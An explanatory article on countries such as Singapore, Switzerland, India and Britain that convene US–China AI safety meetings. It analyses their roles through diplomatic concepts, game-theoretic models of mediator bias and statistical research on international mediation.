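# Bridging states and neutral conveners between rival AI blocs

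## What bridging states and conveners are, and which rivals they bring together

A bridging state is a country that maintains working relations with two rival camps and uses those relations to bring them together. Several governments have tried to bring the United States and China together over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), mostly by hosting meetings of scientists or officials.

At one such meeting, in Singapore on 26 April 2025, more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries discussed which problems in AI safety most needed research. People from Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Shanghai AI Laboratory commented on the same draft as people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the draft changed over several rounds. The outcome was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a list of research topics that the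 participants backed without committing their employers.

Do hosts like Singapore change how the United States and China deal with AI, and can they keep hosting while both powers recruit supporters? An AI bloc is a group of states with common arrangements for AI supply, access or governance under American or Chinese leadership. Each power now has one, and both are recent. Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on supply chains, dates from December 2025. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty body with its seat in Shanghai, dates from July 2026.

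### Why the United States and China, and what they might need a host for

Much of the world's most advanced AI comes from the United States and China, and each treats the technology as a contest with the other. They compete over models, chips and supply chains, and both court partners in Southeast Asia, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump has repeatedly said "whoever wins AI, wins", while Beijing accuses Washington of seeking a monopoly by limiting chip exports. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and linked them to cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

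The United States and China fear AI itself as well as each other's AI. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told ABC News that talks could cover AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological misuse, major model failures and loss of human control, any of which could hurt both countries. Chinese policy documents list finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport as exposed sectors, and the US government also worries about its critical infrastructure. The scientists in Singapore based their case for cooperation on these shared concerns. They pointed out that Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but still share information on aviation safety, because a crash damages the whole industry.

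Observers disagree about how far the aviation comparison applies. Sun sees "meaningful room for cooperation" on shared dangers, whereas Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura calls the room "quite narrow" because each government wants an advantage in so many fields. They may be talking about different things. Neither expects a bargain on chips, and a government gives up much less by sharing a warning about a runaway system than by sharing a chip. But the comparison is weak in one respect, because anyone who has a method for testing whether a model can attack a power grid also learns something about how to attack one.

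The US and Chinese governments talk directly about AI. They met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss it. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Since they can make contact without a host, a host could help only in narrower ways.

A bridging state could provide a meeting place, so that neither side has to travel to the rival's capital. An official or company scientist who would be criticized at home for inviting the other side could accept a third country's invitation with much less explaining to do. Someone also has to choose the guests and ask first, and a bridging state could do that. Singapore's minister for digital development, Teo (2025), told guests in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* that the meeting was taking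 place in the same week as a large machine-learning conference with some 8,500 participants.

If one rival writes the draft text, the other will look for traps in it. In Singapore, an eight-member planning committee wrote the draft. Three members came from American universities, two from Tsinghua, two from the Mila institute in Montreal and one from Singapore's Nanyang Technological University.

### Good offices, mediation and convening

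Diplomats have older names for these kinds of help, good offices and mediation. A third party lending its good offices helps the parties meet by providing a venue, sending invitations or passing messages, but makes no proposals on the substance. A mediator also offers information, proposals or inducements. The United Nations' 1992 handbook on the peaceful settlement of disputes draws a similar line, under which a third party lending its good offices is also mediating if it proposes solutions and discusses them with both sides. Under a strict version of the rule in the Pact of Bogotá, a 1948 treaty among American states, the state that brought the parties together takes no further action once they are talking directly, though it may sit in if they agree.

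In practice, the line between hosting talks and mediating them can blur. In the 1962 talks on West New Guinea, a territory that the Netherlands and Indonesia both claimed, the United Nations asked a "moderator" to help the two sides draft an agenda. He came to think that the secret talks would have to produce the agreement itself. The Singapore meeting was a milder case. A government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, organised it, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*, and two of the agency's staff were among the five people who coordinated the writing. The agency did more than host, but there was little to mediate because the text was about research and neither government was asking the other for anything.

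Mediation and good offices both depend on the parties' consent. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) defines mediation as a process in which a third party assists others "with their consent", and the 1992 handbook sets the same condition for good offices. Either Washington or Beijing can therefore end any host's role by staying away.

A convener is whoever calls, hosts and organises a meeting, with or without a say in its substance. The term is useful because it doesn't specify how much the host does or where it stands between the camps. A convener can be a state, a UN body or a private foundation, and it can be a close ally of one rival. The older terms also come from the settlement of wars and border disputes, so they fit AI only loosely. The United States and China both intend to keep competing in AI rather than settle the contest, though there are some dangers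 both would like to avoid.

### Four hosts in four different positions

People often call all such hosts "neutral". Of the four main ones, only Switzerland is neutral in the proper sense.

Neutrality is a state's standing policy of joining no military alliance and no war. For Switzerland it is also a status in international law. The European powers recognised it in 1815, and the Hague Conventions of 1907 set out what a neutral state may do while others fight. Switzerland has a long record as a go-between, including good offices in the conflict between France and the Algerian independence movement in 1960–1962. But the law of neutrality covers war and does not settle whether a neutral state may join a supply-chain coalition or apply another country's chip controls. On the issues that divide the AI blocs, Switzerland therefore has to decide much as other states do.

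India is non-aligned, meaning it joins neither camp and takes positions issue by issue. It helped found the Non-Aligned Movement in 1961, and today it sits with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad and with China and Russia in BRICS. No treaty requires India to stay non-aligned, and a future government could abandon the policy. India also has a border dispute with China, so it is not an entirely neutral host.

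Singapore's position as a bridging state rests on its ties to both the United States and China. Its minister Josephine Teo said in 2025 that her government had worked with the United States to align their approaches to AI governance, and had put AI safety on the agenda of a digital policy dialogue with China the year before. Officials of the organising agency add, in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, that Singapore chairs the AI governance working group of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Singapore also has its own reasons to host. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) said that Singapore cannot outspend the biggest investors in AI and will compete on trust instead. She called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition".

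The United Kingdom is an American ally, through NATO and close intelligence cooperation. Yet in November 2023 it brought Chinese and American officials together at Bletchley Park for the first of the AI summits. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit (Euronews, 2025). Britain's record raises the question of whether an ally can act as a bridge, and for how long.

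None of these positions guarantees that a host will treat its guests fairly. The United Nations advises mediators that "impartiality is not synonymous with neutrality". An impartial mediator runs a balanced process and has no material interest in the outcome, but may openly hold principles. An ally could therefore be more impartial than a neutral state in a given meeting. Singapore has a material interest because it hopes to attract AI business. That interest gives it no obvious reason to favour Washington over Beijing, though it is a reason to want meetings that look successful.

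### Officials, experts and mixtures of the two

Meetings also differ by who takes part. Track 1 meetings are talks between officials. One example is the November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, which China hosted with no third country present. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders agreed a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

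Track 1.5 dialogues bring together private experts and officials attending in an unofficial capacity. Jennifer Staats of the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) says the format appeals because officials can go beyond their talking points and try out ideas without fear of seeing them in public. Such dialogues can last for years, and NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear risks, cites a US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy that two American policy institutes ran from 2004 until 2019.

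The 2025 Singapore meeting was also Track 1.5. Its listed contributors included staff of the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes, the EU's AI Office and several Singaporean agencies, but nobody from a US federal agency or a Chinese ministry. Between the United States and China, the meeting was therefore closer to Track 2, which means talks between private experts only.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought senior Chinese and Western computer scientists together since 2023, are an example of Track 2. Experts can speak more freely when no official is listening, but they cannot commit anyone to anything. Their ideas have to reach governments through, for example, a confidential briefing, a memo or a newspaper article, and Staats thinks unofficial talks do best when they have some connection to formal policy. Enthusiasts like to cite the 1993 Oslo Accords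 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization as a precedent, because they began as Track 2 and ended as Track 1.

### Three measures of success

Hosts tend to describe their meetings as successful, so it helps to fix in advance what would count.

1. Both sides attend. This is the easiest thing to check, provided one asks who came: a professor, a company scientist and a deputy minister are different kinds of attendance.
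2. They agree a text. Here the subject matters as much as the signatures. A technical agenda deals with research and measurement, a governance agenda with rules, limits and who enforces them. The Singapore Consensus keeps to technical questions and expressly leaves out AI policy research. A text that both sides accept is also worth more than two readouts, meaning each government's own published summary, which may differ on what happened.
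3. Someone behaves differently afterwards. A laboratory might change how it tests its models, or a government might pay for research it would not otherwise have paid for. In May 2026 Teo spoke of offers of funding for projects that the Consensus had given priority. Such offers would meet this measure once the money was spent, and only if the meeting was the reason for it.

The third measure arguably asks too much of a one-day scientific exchange. Rosarie Tucci, also of USIP, advises organisers to set achievable objectives, and some dialogues aim only to build relationships. This objection is fair for a single meeting but weaker for a series that runs for years, because it is hard to tell whether the series has built any trust if none shows in attendance, in a text or in conduct.

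Under the third measure, a host may also get credit for a change that was coming anyway, because rivals who agree to meet may already be inclined to cooperate. The United Nations handbook acknowledges that the outcome of good offices "depends entirely upon the attitude of the parties".

### The evidence and its weak points

No single kind of evidence shows both whether hosts matter and whether they can last. The kinds below are all relevant, but each has a typical weakness.

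- Theories of mediation explain how a third party could help, but their authors mostly had armed conflicts in mind.
- Statistical studies compare large numbers of conflicts with and without a mediator. They are open to a selection effect: the conflicts that get a mediator differ from the start from those that do not, and the difference can pass for the mediator's work.
- Cold War history offers finished cases and open archives. The cases are few, and the successes are better remembered than the conferences that came to nothing.
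- The records and texts of AI meetings are the most direct evidence, and the thinnest. Mediators and parties are often reluctant even afterwards to put more than generalities on record.
- Data on visas, travel advice and sanctions show who is able to attend. They do not show who would have come.
- Following one state over several years can reveal whether its hosting changed when its alignment did, although with four states, and much else changing in the same years, other explanations will usually fit too.
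- Membership lists of the two AI blocs show who joined what. Joining can be cheap, above all where the founding document is non-binding, and a member may go on talking to the other side as before.

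## Theory: what a third party can add, and whether it must be impartial

Mathematical models of mediation support the common view that a go-between should favour neither side, but only under certain conditions. In some models a biased mediator does better, and in others no mediator can improve on direct talks. The results depend largely on what the rivals do not know about each other and whether the third party knows it.

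### Three roles, and the right moment

Zartman and Touval (1985) identified three mediator roles in a study of eight international mediations. A communicator carries messages, a formulator proposes terms, and a manipulator uses leverage, such as rewards or threats, to make a settlement more attractive than holding out. They argue that mediators step in because they have an interest in the conflict or its outcome, and that the parties accept them for the result they can produce rather than for their neutrality. Bercovitch and Lee (2003), in *Mediating International Conflicts*, divide mediation strategies more coarsely into directive and non-directive.

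The communicator's job is close to good offices, and Switzerland acts as a communicator when it lends Geneva as a venue. Singapore is also a formulator to some extent, since staff of a government agency helped coordinate the writing of the Singapore Consensus. The United Kingdom and India are formulators when they draft summit declarations. None of the four is a manipulator between Washington and Beijing. India's large market gives it some bargaining power with AI companies, but hardly enough to make either government give up an advantage.

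Timing may matter more than the choice of mediator. The political scientist I. William Zartman argues that rivals negotiate seriously only when a conflict is "ripe", meaning that both sides feel stuck in a deadlock that hurts them and see a possible way out through talks. In *Negotiation and Conflict Management*, Zartman (2007) writes that the parties then stop seeing the conflict as a Prisoner's Dilemma and start seeing it as a game of Chicken. The worst result for a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate while the other does not, whereas in Chicken it is that neither gives way, so each player would rather yield than go on. The National Research Council's *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) quotes Henry Kissinger as calling stalemate "the most propitious condition for settlement". The United States Institute of Peace's *Timing Mediation Initiatives* gives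 mediators similar advice and sets out steps for judging whether a conflict is ripe.

By this standard the AI contest as a whole is not ripe, because both governments still expect to gain by continuing it, but some dangers within it may be. The US–China channel for AI incidents concerns accidents that could hurt both countries, and a serious accident might make the two governments willing to discuss more. A host cannot create the painful deadlock, but it can help the parties find a way out by showing what an agreement might look like. Critics have called the theory circular, since it is easy to call a conflict ripe once the parties have settled it. To avoid this, analysts have to judge ripeness before a settlement, for example from what leaders say they stand to lose by carrying on.

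### Why a mediator that only wants peace is not believed

Rivals often clash because one misjudges the other. For example, a government may hold out because it wrongly expects its opponent to back down. A third party that knew the opponent would not back down could warn the government. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) works out when the government should believe such a warning. It treats the warning as "cheap talk", the economists' term for a message that does not in itself help or hurt the sender. Cheap talk is informative only if the sender has a reason to tell the truth.

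Suppose, for example, that country A can either stand firm against country B or accept a compromise. Standing firm is worth 1 to A if B yields and −1 if B does not, because the two then clash. Compromise is worth 0.2 and avoids a clash. If A thinks B will yield with probability q, standing firm is worth q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, on average, which is more than 0.2 only if q is above 0.6.

Suppose A initially estimates a 0.7 probability that B will yield. A will stand firm, with an expected payoff of 0.4 and a 30% risk of a clash. Now suppose a mediator has a private report on B that is right 80% of the time. A's estimate should fall to about 0.37 if the report is that B will hold out, and rise to about 0.90 if the report is that B will yield. If A saw the report directly, it would compromise whenever B was reported to be firm, and the risk of a clash would drop from 30% to 6%.

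Side A hears only what the mediator chooses to tell it. Suppose the mediator wants to prevent a clash and has no view on the terms.

1. If its report is that B will hold out, it tells A so, and A compromises.
2. If its report is that B will yield, the truth would lead A to stand firm. There is still a 10% chance that B holds out after all and the two clash.
3. By telling A that B is firm, the mediator can remove even that risk. It therefore gives the same warning whatever the report.
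4. A can work this out. A warning that always comes carries no information, so A's estimate stays at 0.7. It stands firm, and the risk of a clash is still 30%.

If the mediator has the same payoffs as A, it does best by telling the truth. When B looks likely to yield, the mediator gets about 0.81 by being honest and only 0.2 by giving a false warning. When B looks firm, it gets 0.2 by being honest and about −0.26 by giving false reassurance. A can therefore believe a warning that B is firm, and compromise.

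The mediator need not agree with A fully. Suppose it loses 1 from any clash and counts A's other payoffs at a weight w, so that it gets w if B yields and 0.2w from a compromise. In this example, it is honest if w is between about 0.14 and 3.75. If w is lower, it cares too little about A's share and always urges compromise. If w is higher, it wants A to win so much that it would tell A to stand firm against the evidence.

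In Kydd's own model, A can make an offer of any size, and B's cost of fighting can take any value within a range. In his illustrative example, the report is right only 60% of the time, and the limits for the weight are about 0.78 and 1.38. With those numbers, a slight leaning toward A would not be enough, so the mediator would have to want nearly what A wants.

A mediator that favours B has even more reason to exaggerate B's firmness, so A should discount its warnings too. Kydd argues that American mediation over the Falkland Islands failed in 1982 because Argentina saw the United States as Britain's friend. By the same logic, Britain could credibly tell Washington that Beijing will not move on some point of AI policy, but could not credibly tell Beijing the same about Washington.

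Kydd adds that useful mediators are rare, because a state close to one side may have little new information about the other. Britain, for example, probably knows more about American AI laboratories than about the Chinese ones Washington would want to hear about.

In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue that an unbiased mediator can be believed if it is a democracy. A democratic government that deceives the parties would suffer politically at home, they argue, because its press is more likely to expose the attempt. The argument is weaker for confidential talks, where deception is less likely to be discovered.

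### Trust, where bias does harm

In *The Honest Broker*, a working paper that preceded his 2006 article on mediators and trust, Kydd (2005) considered a different problem, in which both countries would gain from cooperating but each fears that the other will take advantage. Sharing details of a dangerous AI failure could be an example, since the recipient could use them to look for weaknesses and give nothing back.

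In the model, each side gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it loses *a* and the other side gains *b*. A side with *b* above 1 will always cheat. A side with *b* of 1 or less will cooperate if it is confident enough that the other side will too. For example, if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, it should cooperate only if it thinks the other side is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate.

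The mediator knows something about each side's past behavior and tells each in private whether to trust the other. If it cares only about getting cooperation, it will vouch for both sides regardless of what it knows, so neither should believe it. If it is biased towards A, it can honestly warn A about B, but it would vouch for A to B even when it expected A to cheat. In a single encounter, the only mediator with a reason to be honest to both sides is one that would rather see no deal than see either side exploited, which Kydd calls "exploitation averse". In a dispute over terms, a mediator has this preference if it wants a moderate settlement and doesn't fear conflict so much that it would accept any agreement.

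Kydd's two answers therefore apply under different conditions:

- Bias is necessary when the uncertainty is about resolve, meaning whether the rival will hold out, and the mediator has to persuade one side to concede. The 2003 model allows a mediator to lean towards one side or to be indifferent to the terms, but not to prefer something in between.
- Bias is fatal when the uncertainty is about whether the rival will cheat, both sides have to believe the mediator, and they deal with it only once.
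- Limited bias is tolerable in the trust model if the mediator expects further work, values it enough, and would lose it by vouching for a side that then cheats. Under the same conditions, a mediator that only wants cooperation can be honest as well.

Some of the disagreement over impartiality is about what the word means. Many people would call a mediator that wants a moderate settlement impartial, even though it has firm preferences about the outcome. Singapore may be such a mediator, because it depends on both powers and would probably suffer if either deceived the other over AI. It also has a reputation to protect because it hosts meetings repeatedly, much as Kydd suggests of the Scandinavian states that specialise in resolving conflicts. But Singapore wants its meetings to look successful, which gives it a reason to vouch for its guests too easily. That temptation should be greatest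 for the host of a single large summit, where the reward is immediate and there may be no second meeting.

### What if the mediator knows only what the parties tell it?

Both of Kydd's models assume that the mediator has information, and examine whether it would pass that information on honestly. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) asked how the mediator gets the information. They found that if it comes from the parties, the mediator adds nothing to direct talks between them.

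In their example, A makes a demand and B either accepts it or fights. B's cost of fighting is 0.1 or 0.5 of the prize with equal probability, and only B knows which. A can make a modest demand that B will accept in either case, or a larger one that B will accept only if its cost is high. If p is A's chance of winning a fight, the modest demand gives A p + 0.1 for certain and the larger one gives it p + 0.2 on average. A therefore makes the larger demand, which leads to war half the time.

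A low-cost B would like to warn A in advance, but A cannot believe the warning because a high-cost B would give the same one to get the gentler demand. A mediator doesn't remove this difficulty. If A will believe what the mediator passes on, a high-cost B has the same reason to lie to the mediator as to A. If A will not believe it, B can safely be frank with the mediator, but doing so changes nothing. Fey and Ramsay prove this for a broad class of bargaining games in which either side can refuse a settlement and the uncertainty is about costs. The result holds whichever side the mediator favours and however many private messages it carries.

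A host that learns about American and Chinese intentions only from its American and Chinese guests is in this position. Fey and Ramsay contrast intentions with facts that an outsider can check, such as how much oil lies under a disputed territory. The nearest equivalent in AI is how a model performs on a test for dangerous abilities. A host with a good testing institute and access to the models could find that out for itself, but it still would not know how much risk either government is prepared to accept.

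In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) reached a more favourable result for mediators with no information of their own. They used mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead people to reveal what they privately know. In their model, each side is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength. The mediator privately asks each side how strong it is, then recommends how to divide the prize.

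When a strong side faces a weak one, the mediator sometimes recommends an unequal division and sometimes an equal one. A strong side that is offered half cannot tell whether its opponent is weak, so it has no clear reason to fight for more. When both sides claim to be strong, the mediator sometimes walks out, and conflict follows. Without that threat, weak sides would claim to be strong. A weak side is more willing to admit weakness to the mediator than to its opponent, because the opponent may never learn of the admission.

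Mediation can reduce the risk of conflict substantially. Suppose each side is strong with probability 0.4, conflict destroys a quarter of the prize, and a strong side fighting a weak one would take 80% of what remains. The formulas of Hörner and colleagues then give a conflict risk of about 11% after the best honest face-to-face exchange and about 5% with the best mediation.

The two papers reach different results because countries hide different things in each model. In Fey and Ramsay's model, a country hides its own cost of fighting, which does not affect what its opponent would get from a fight. In the model of Hörner and colleagues, it hides its strength, which affects what both sides would get. The United States and China are probably unsure of each other's strength, such as how far the other has got with an unreleased model, and of each other's willingness to bear costs, such as how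 much the other would give up for safety.

The favourable result also needs a mediator that can keep secrets and commit to walking out. Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator that cannot make that commitment may do no better than direct talks. A government that has invited ministers and the press to a summit would find it very hard to end the meeting without an agreement.

### Hosts that need no information

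A host with no special knowledge can still be useful, for example by helping rivals coordinate. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who want to coordinate often settle on whichever option stands out, which he called a focal point. Suppose two governments would be equally happy with either of two formats for reporting AI incidents, provided both use the same one. If each chooses at random, they match half the time. If a host publicly proposes one format, both can adopt it, and neither gains by departing from it. The host needs no leverage or private knowledge, and Fey and Ramsay exclude such coordination problems from their result. Impartiality matters again if each government prefers its own format, because the host's proposal then decides which one has to switch.

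A host can also provide political cover. Fey and Ramsay point out that some rivals have no embassies in each other's countries, and that others would face opposition at home to direct talks, as Israel's government did before the Oslo Accords. The United States and China have embassies and talk openly, so only domestic opposition could be a problem for them. A host with a reputation for neutrality can help with this even if it privately favors one side, because domestic audiences judge by appearances. A meeting in London would probably give Chinese officials less cover than one in Geneva or Singapore.

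Experts are the third route. Peter Haas's *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992) uses the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. Governments turn to such experts when they face a problem they do not understand. If the experts in different countries agree, their advice will push their governments in the same direction. Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) applies the idea to nuclear arms control, which it traces to American strategists whose thinking later reached the Soviet Union. The host's role is to let the experts meet often enough to form a common view.

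The scientists who met in Singapore only partly fit Haas's definition. They agreed on which questions need research, which is less than agreeing on causes, and their text leaves out policy research. A government may also pick advisers who already share its views, which makes it hard to tell whether the experts changed its policy.

### What the theories predict

The models' conclusions depend on their assumptions, and mathematics cannot settle whether Washington and Beijing are more uncertain about each other's strength, resolve or honesty, or whether any host knows something they do not. The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker, whereas many participants in AI meetings are scientists who cannot make concessions. Honest mediation is not guaranteed even where a model allows it, because Kydd's models always have another equilibrium in which the parties ignore the mediator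 and its messages convey no information.

The theories do make different predictions about AI hosts, and evidence can test them.

1. If ripeness decides the matter, results will depend on the rivals' situation more than on the host. Officials should attend in greater numbers, and agree to more, after an incident that alarms both capitals. Talks on chip controls should get nowhere, whoever hosts them.
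2. If the problem is resolve, an allied host will mainly influence its own ally. Britain might talk Washington into a concession, but not Beijing. Statistical studies have tested the general claim that the side a mediator favours concedes more.
3. If the problem is trust, hosts of a continuing series should do better than hosts of a single summit, provided they are sometimes willing to say that a guest has fallen short. Praise for every guest at every meeting carries no information.
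4. If Fey and Ramsay are right, hosts with test results of their own should achieve more than hosts that only carry messages. Where the United States and China already have a working direct channel, a message-carrier should add nothing.
5. If confidentiality is what counts, separate private sessions should produce more than open summits, especially under a host that has shown it will stop a meeting. This is the hardest prediction to check, because successful sessions may leave no public record.
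6. If hosts mainly provide cover, demand for third-country venues should rise when direct contact is embarrassing at home and fall when the two presidents visit each other openly.
7. If focal points or expert communities matter, definitions and tests from a meeting should turn up later in both governments' documents. For the expert account, one should also be able to trace them through participants who advise those governments. A host deserves less credit if the same wording was already in circulation before anyone met.

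## Statistical studies of mediation

Political scientists have compiled records of hundreds of international crises, territorial disputes and civil wars, and compared those with a mediator to those without. Their results suggest that mediators who mainly help the parties talk do more for lasting calm than those who press for a deal, and that mediators do better when they know the parties well. The studies disagree about the effects of a mediator's bias. Mediators do not enter conflicts at random, which complicates all of these comparisons.

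### Why mediation can look useless when it helps

Third parties mediated about 30% of international crises between 1918 and 1996, and almost two-thirds of those between 1990 and 1996. At first sight, mediation seems less effective than direct negotiation, because mediated disputes end in a peace treaty less often than disputes that the parties negotiate alone, and mediated agreements are more likely to fail. The Issue Correlates of War dataset, which covers claims between states from 1816 to 2001, lists 532 mediation attempts. In 219 of them (41%), the parties complied with a mediated agreement or settled the whole claim.

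But governments tend to accept a mediator after failing to settle by themselves, so mediators get the harder cases. A speaker quoted in a paper from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) noted that more people die in a hospital than in a student health centre, which doesn't mean the hospital is worse at curing them.

Suppose there are 200 disputes, 100 easy and 100 hard. Without a mediator, the parties settle 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. A mediator raises those figures to 90% and 35%. Mediators take on 80 of the hard disputes and 10 of the easy ones.

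| | Settled with a mediator | Settled without |
|---|---|---|
| Easy disputes | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Hard disputes | 28 of 80 (35%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All disputes | 37 of 90 (41%) | 76 of 110 (69%) |

Mediation helps with both kinds of dispute, even though it looks harmful in the bottom row. Without mediators, the parties would have settled only 24 of the 90 disputes in the middle column instead of 37.

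The distortion can also make a mediator look more effective than it is. If a mediator that made no difference took on 80 of the easy disputes and 10 of the hard ones, 73% of its cases would end in a settlement, compared with 31% of the rest. Some mediators do favor easier cases. *Research on Bias in Mediation* (Svensson 2013) reports that insiders, such as religious and civic leaders from the country at war, tend to choose the easiest conflicts. Democracies also tend to avoid the most intense civil wars, probably because voters may punish a leader for a failed intervention. For AI meetings, overstating the mediator's effect is the bigger worry, because Washington and Beijing will most readily agree to attend when their positions are already close.

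### How researchers correct for it

Gartner and Bercovitch, in *Overcoming obstacles to peace*, try to separate two opposing influences on how long a settlement lasts. Mediators get the disputes whose settlements were unlikely to last anyway, but they also help resolve the underlying issues, which makes a settlement last longer.

The simplest correction is to compare disputes with similar recorded features, such as the number of deaths, the length of the fighting and the balance of power. This amounts to reading the table one row at a time. It accounts only for recorded kinds of difficulty, and no dataset includes leaders' private willingness to compromise.

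A more ambitious method uses two equations. The first estimates how likely each dispute was to get a mediator, and the second estimates how it ended. The researcher then checks whether disputes that unexpectedly got a mediator also ended worse than expected. If they did, they were probably harder to resolve in some way that nobody recorded, and the estimate of the mediator's effect goes up.

To do this reliably, a researcher needs a factor that affects whether a mediator arrives but has no other influence on the outcome, and such factors are hard to find. For example, a conflict near a country that often mediates may be more likely to get a mediator, but that country may also be sending weapons or taking in refugees. Without a suitable factor, the estimate depends largely on assumptions about the shape of the statistical distributions.

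After such corrections, mediation usually looks helpful. There is good reason to trust the direction of the change, since mediators clearly do get many hard cases, but less reason to trust its size. A correction that suits one kind of conflict may not suit another. Svensson reports, for example, that the parties to civil wars accept mediation only in the most costly conflicts, but that this is not true of conflicts between states.

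An experiment avoids the problem by assigning mediators at random. Salmon (2012) had 110 people from the United States and Turkey negotiate a community dispute in pairs, and randomly gave each pair a computer mediator that proposed terms, one that used rewards and penalties, or none. Each condition had about 18 pairs, and the dispute was very different from a contest between governments. *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) used both experiments and historical data. In the historical data, compromise was more common in crises that had a mediator.

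### Agreement now or calm later

The best-known comparison of mediation styles is *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues, 2006), which uses International Crisis Behavior data on crises from 1918 to 2001. A crisis enters that dataset when a country's leaders see a threat to basic values, little time to respond and a higher chance of fighting. The paper distinguishes three styles (facilitation, formulation and manipulation), which match Zartman and Touval's communicator, formulator and manipulator.

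Manipulation had the strongest effect on whether the parties signed a formal agreement and on whether the crisis eased. Facilitation did most to reduce long-term tension, measured in the dataset by whether the same rivals had another crisis within five years. That is a demanding test because almost half of all crises since 1918 were repeats.

Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, used crises from the same period to study how mediated agreements hold up over time. In the short run, he argues, a mediator makes it easier to find terms that both sides accept. But the mediator may also create artificial incentives to sign, which weaken as its influence wanes and the parties' demands change. The agreement can then be less durable than one the parties would have reached alone. Beardsley extended the argument in a 2011 book. According to Social Science Space's *The Study of Conflict Mediation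 by Political Scientists* (2012), he found the trade-off strongest where the mediator used heavy pressure. Groups of mediators and intergovernmental organisations also did relatively poorly at securing long-term peace.

*Using the Right Tool for the Job* (Beardsley 2013) gives the 1993 Arusha Accords as the worst example of too much pressure. Outsiders pushed the Rwandan government and the rebels into a deal and promised peacekeepers to guarantee it. The force arrived slowly and was weaker than expected, and the genocide followed in 1994. The contrasting case is Aceh, in Indonesia, where former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, who had no rewards or threats to offer, helped write an agreement after the 2004 tsunami and Indonesian military gains had already made both sides readier to settle. Beardsley concedes that such light mediation does well when a conflict is ripe for settlement but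 may add little otherwise.

A study of mediation attempts in civil wars from 1989 to 2006, summarised by Peace Science Digest, found that mediators with material power were better at getting agreements signed, but agreements lasted longer when the mediators' influence came from their credibility.

The claim that mediated peace weakens over time faces a serious objection about how to interpret the statistics. Researchers usually estimate the rate at which peace breaks down in each period among the cases where it has lasted until then. In Beardsley's data, mediation lowers this rate at first and raises it later. *Quantifying Change Over Time* (Ruhe 2018) showed that such a pattern does not mean mediation does harm overall.

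If peace broke down at 2% a year with mediation and 10% a year without it for the first five years, and at 8% and 5% after that, about 60% of mediated cases would still be at peace after ten years, against 46% of unmediated ones. Mediated cases would fail faster after the fifth year, but many more of them would have survived until then. A larger share of unmediated cases would be at peace only after about 18 years. Ruhe reanalysed the data on conflicts between states and concluded that earlier interpretations were misleading. Mediators may well lose influence over time, as Beardsley says, but that does not mean the parties would have done better without mediation.

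Chen, Lyu and Flint (2024) argue that agreements in civil wars last longer when third parties help to carry them out as well as design them. A change of leader in the mediating country also seems to prolong conflicts. Among mediated civil conflicts between 1946 and 2017, those with such a change lasted up to twice as long as the rest.

### Information and bias

Burcu Savun (2008), in *Information, Bias, and Mediation Success*, tested whether mediators succeed by supplying information. In her data on international disputes, mediators did better when they had more information about the parties, and biased mediators also did better. Savun distinguished absolute bias, the strength of a mediator's ties to a party, from relative bias, how much closer the mediator is to one party than to the other. By these definitions, Singapore, which has close ties to both the United States and China, has considerable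 absolute bias but little relative bias.

Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels, in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation*, similarly argue that individual diplomats are harder to mislead when they know the country, the combatants and local civil society. This fits Fey and Ramsay's result that a mediator adds nothing if it knows only what the parties tell it. Selection could still explain part of the pattern if governments send their most experienced diplomats to the conflicts they think they can settle.

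The evidence on bias comes mostly from civil wars. Svensson classes a mediator as biased if it has previously supported one side. In data on internal conflicts from 1989 to 2003, he found that mediators biased towards the government were particularly effective at producing settlements. He argues that a government fears rebels will exploit any recognition they receive from it, and that a mediator on the government's side eases this fear.

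Svensson's *Who Brings Which Peace?* (2009) compared the contents of peace agreements signed since 1989. He argues that neutral mediators mainly want the war to end and so hurry the parties into weaker agreements. Agreements brokered by biased mediators provided for power-sharing, the return of displaced civilians and security guarantees from outsiders more often than those brokered by neutral ones. Svensson judged agreements by whether they contained provisions that earlier research had linked to lasting peace, not by how long peace lasted. He also counted a team of mediators as biased if any member was, so neutral members may have helped secure some of these provisions.

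Theory predicted that an allied host would mainly win concessions from its own ally. Svensson thinks biased mediators can "deliver" their side, but the agreements show that they also protect it. Mediators who favoured rebels tended to secure a share of political power and outside guarantees, while those who favoured governments tended to secure amnesties for officials and soldiers. A favoured side may therefore give way on the main issue in return for protection, but the final text does not record who conceded first.

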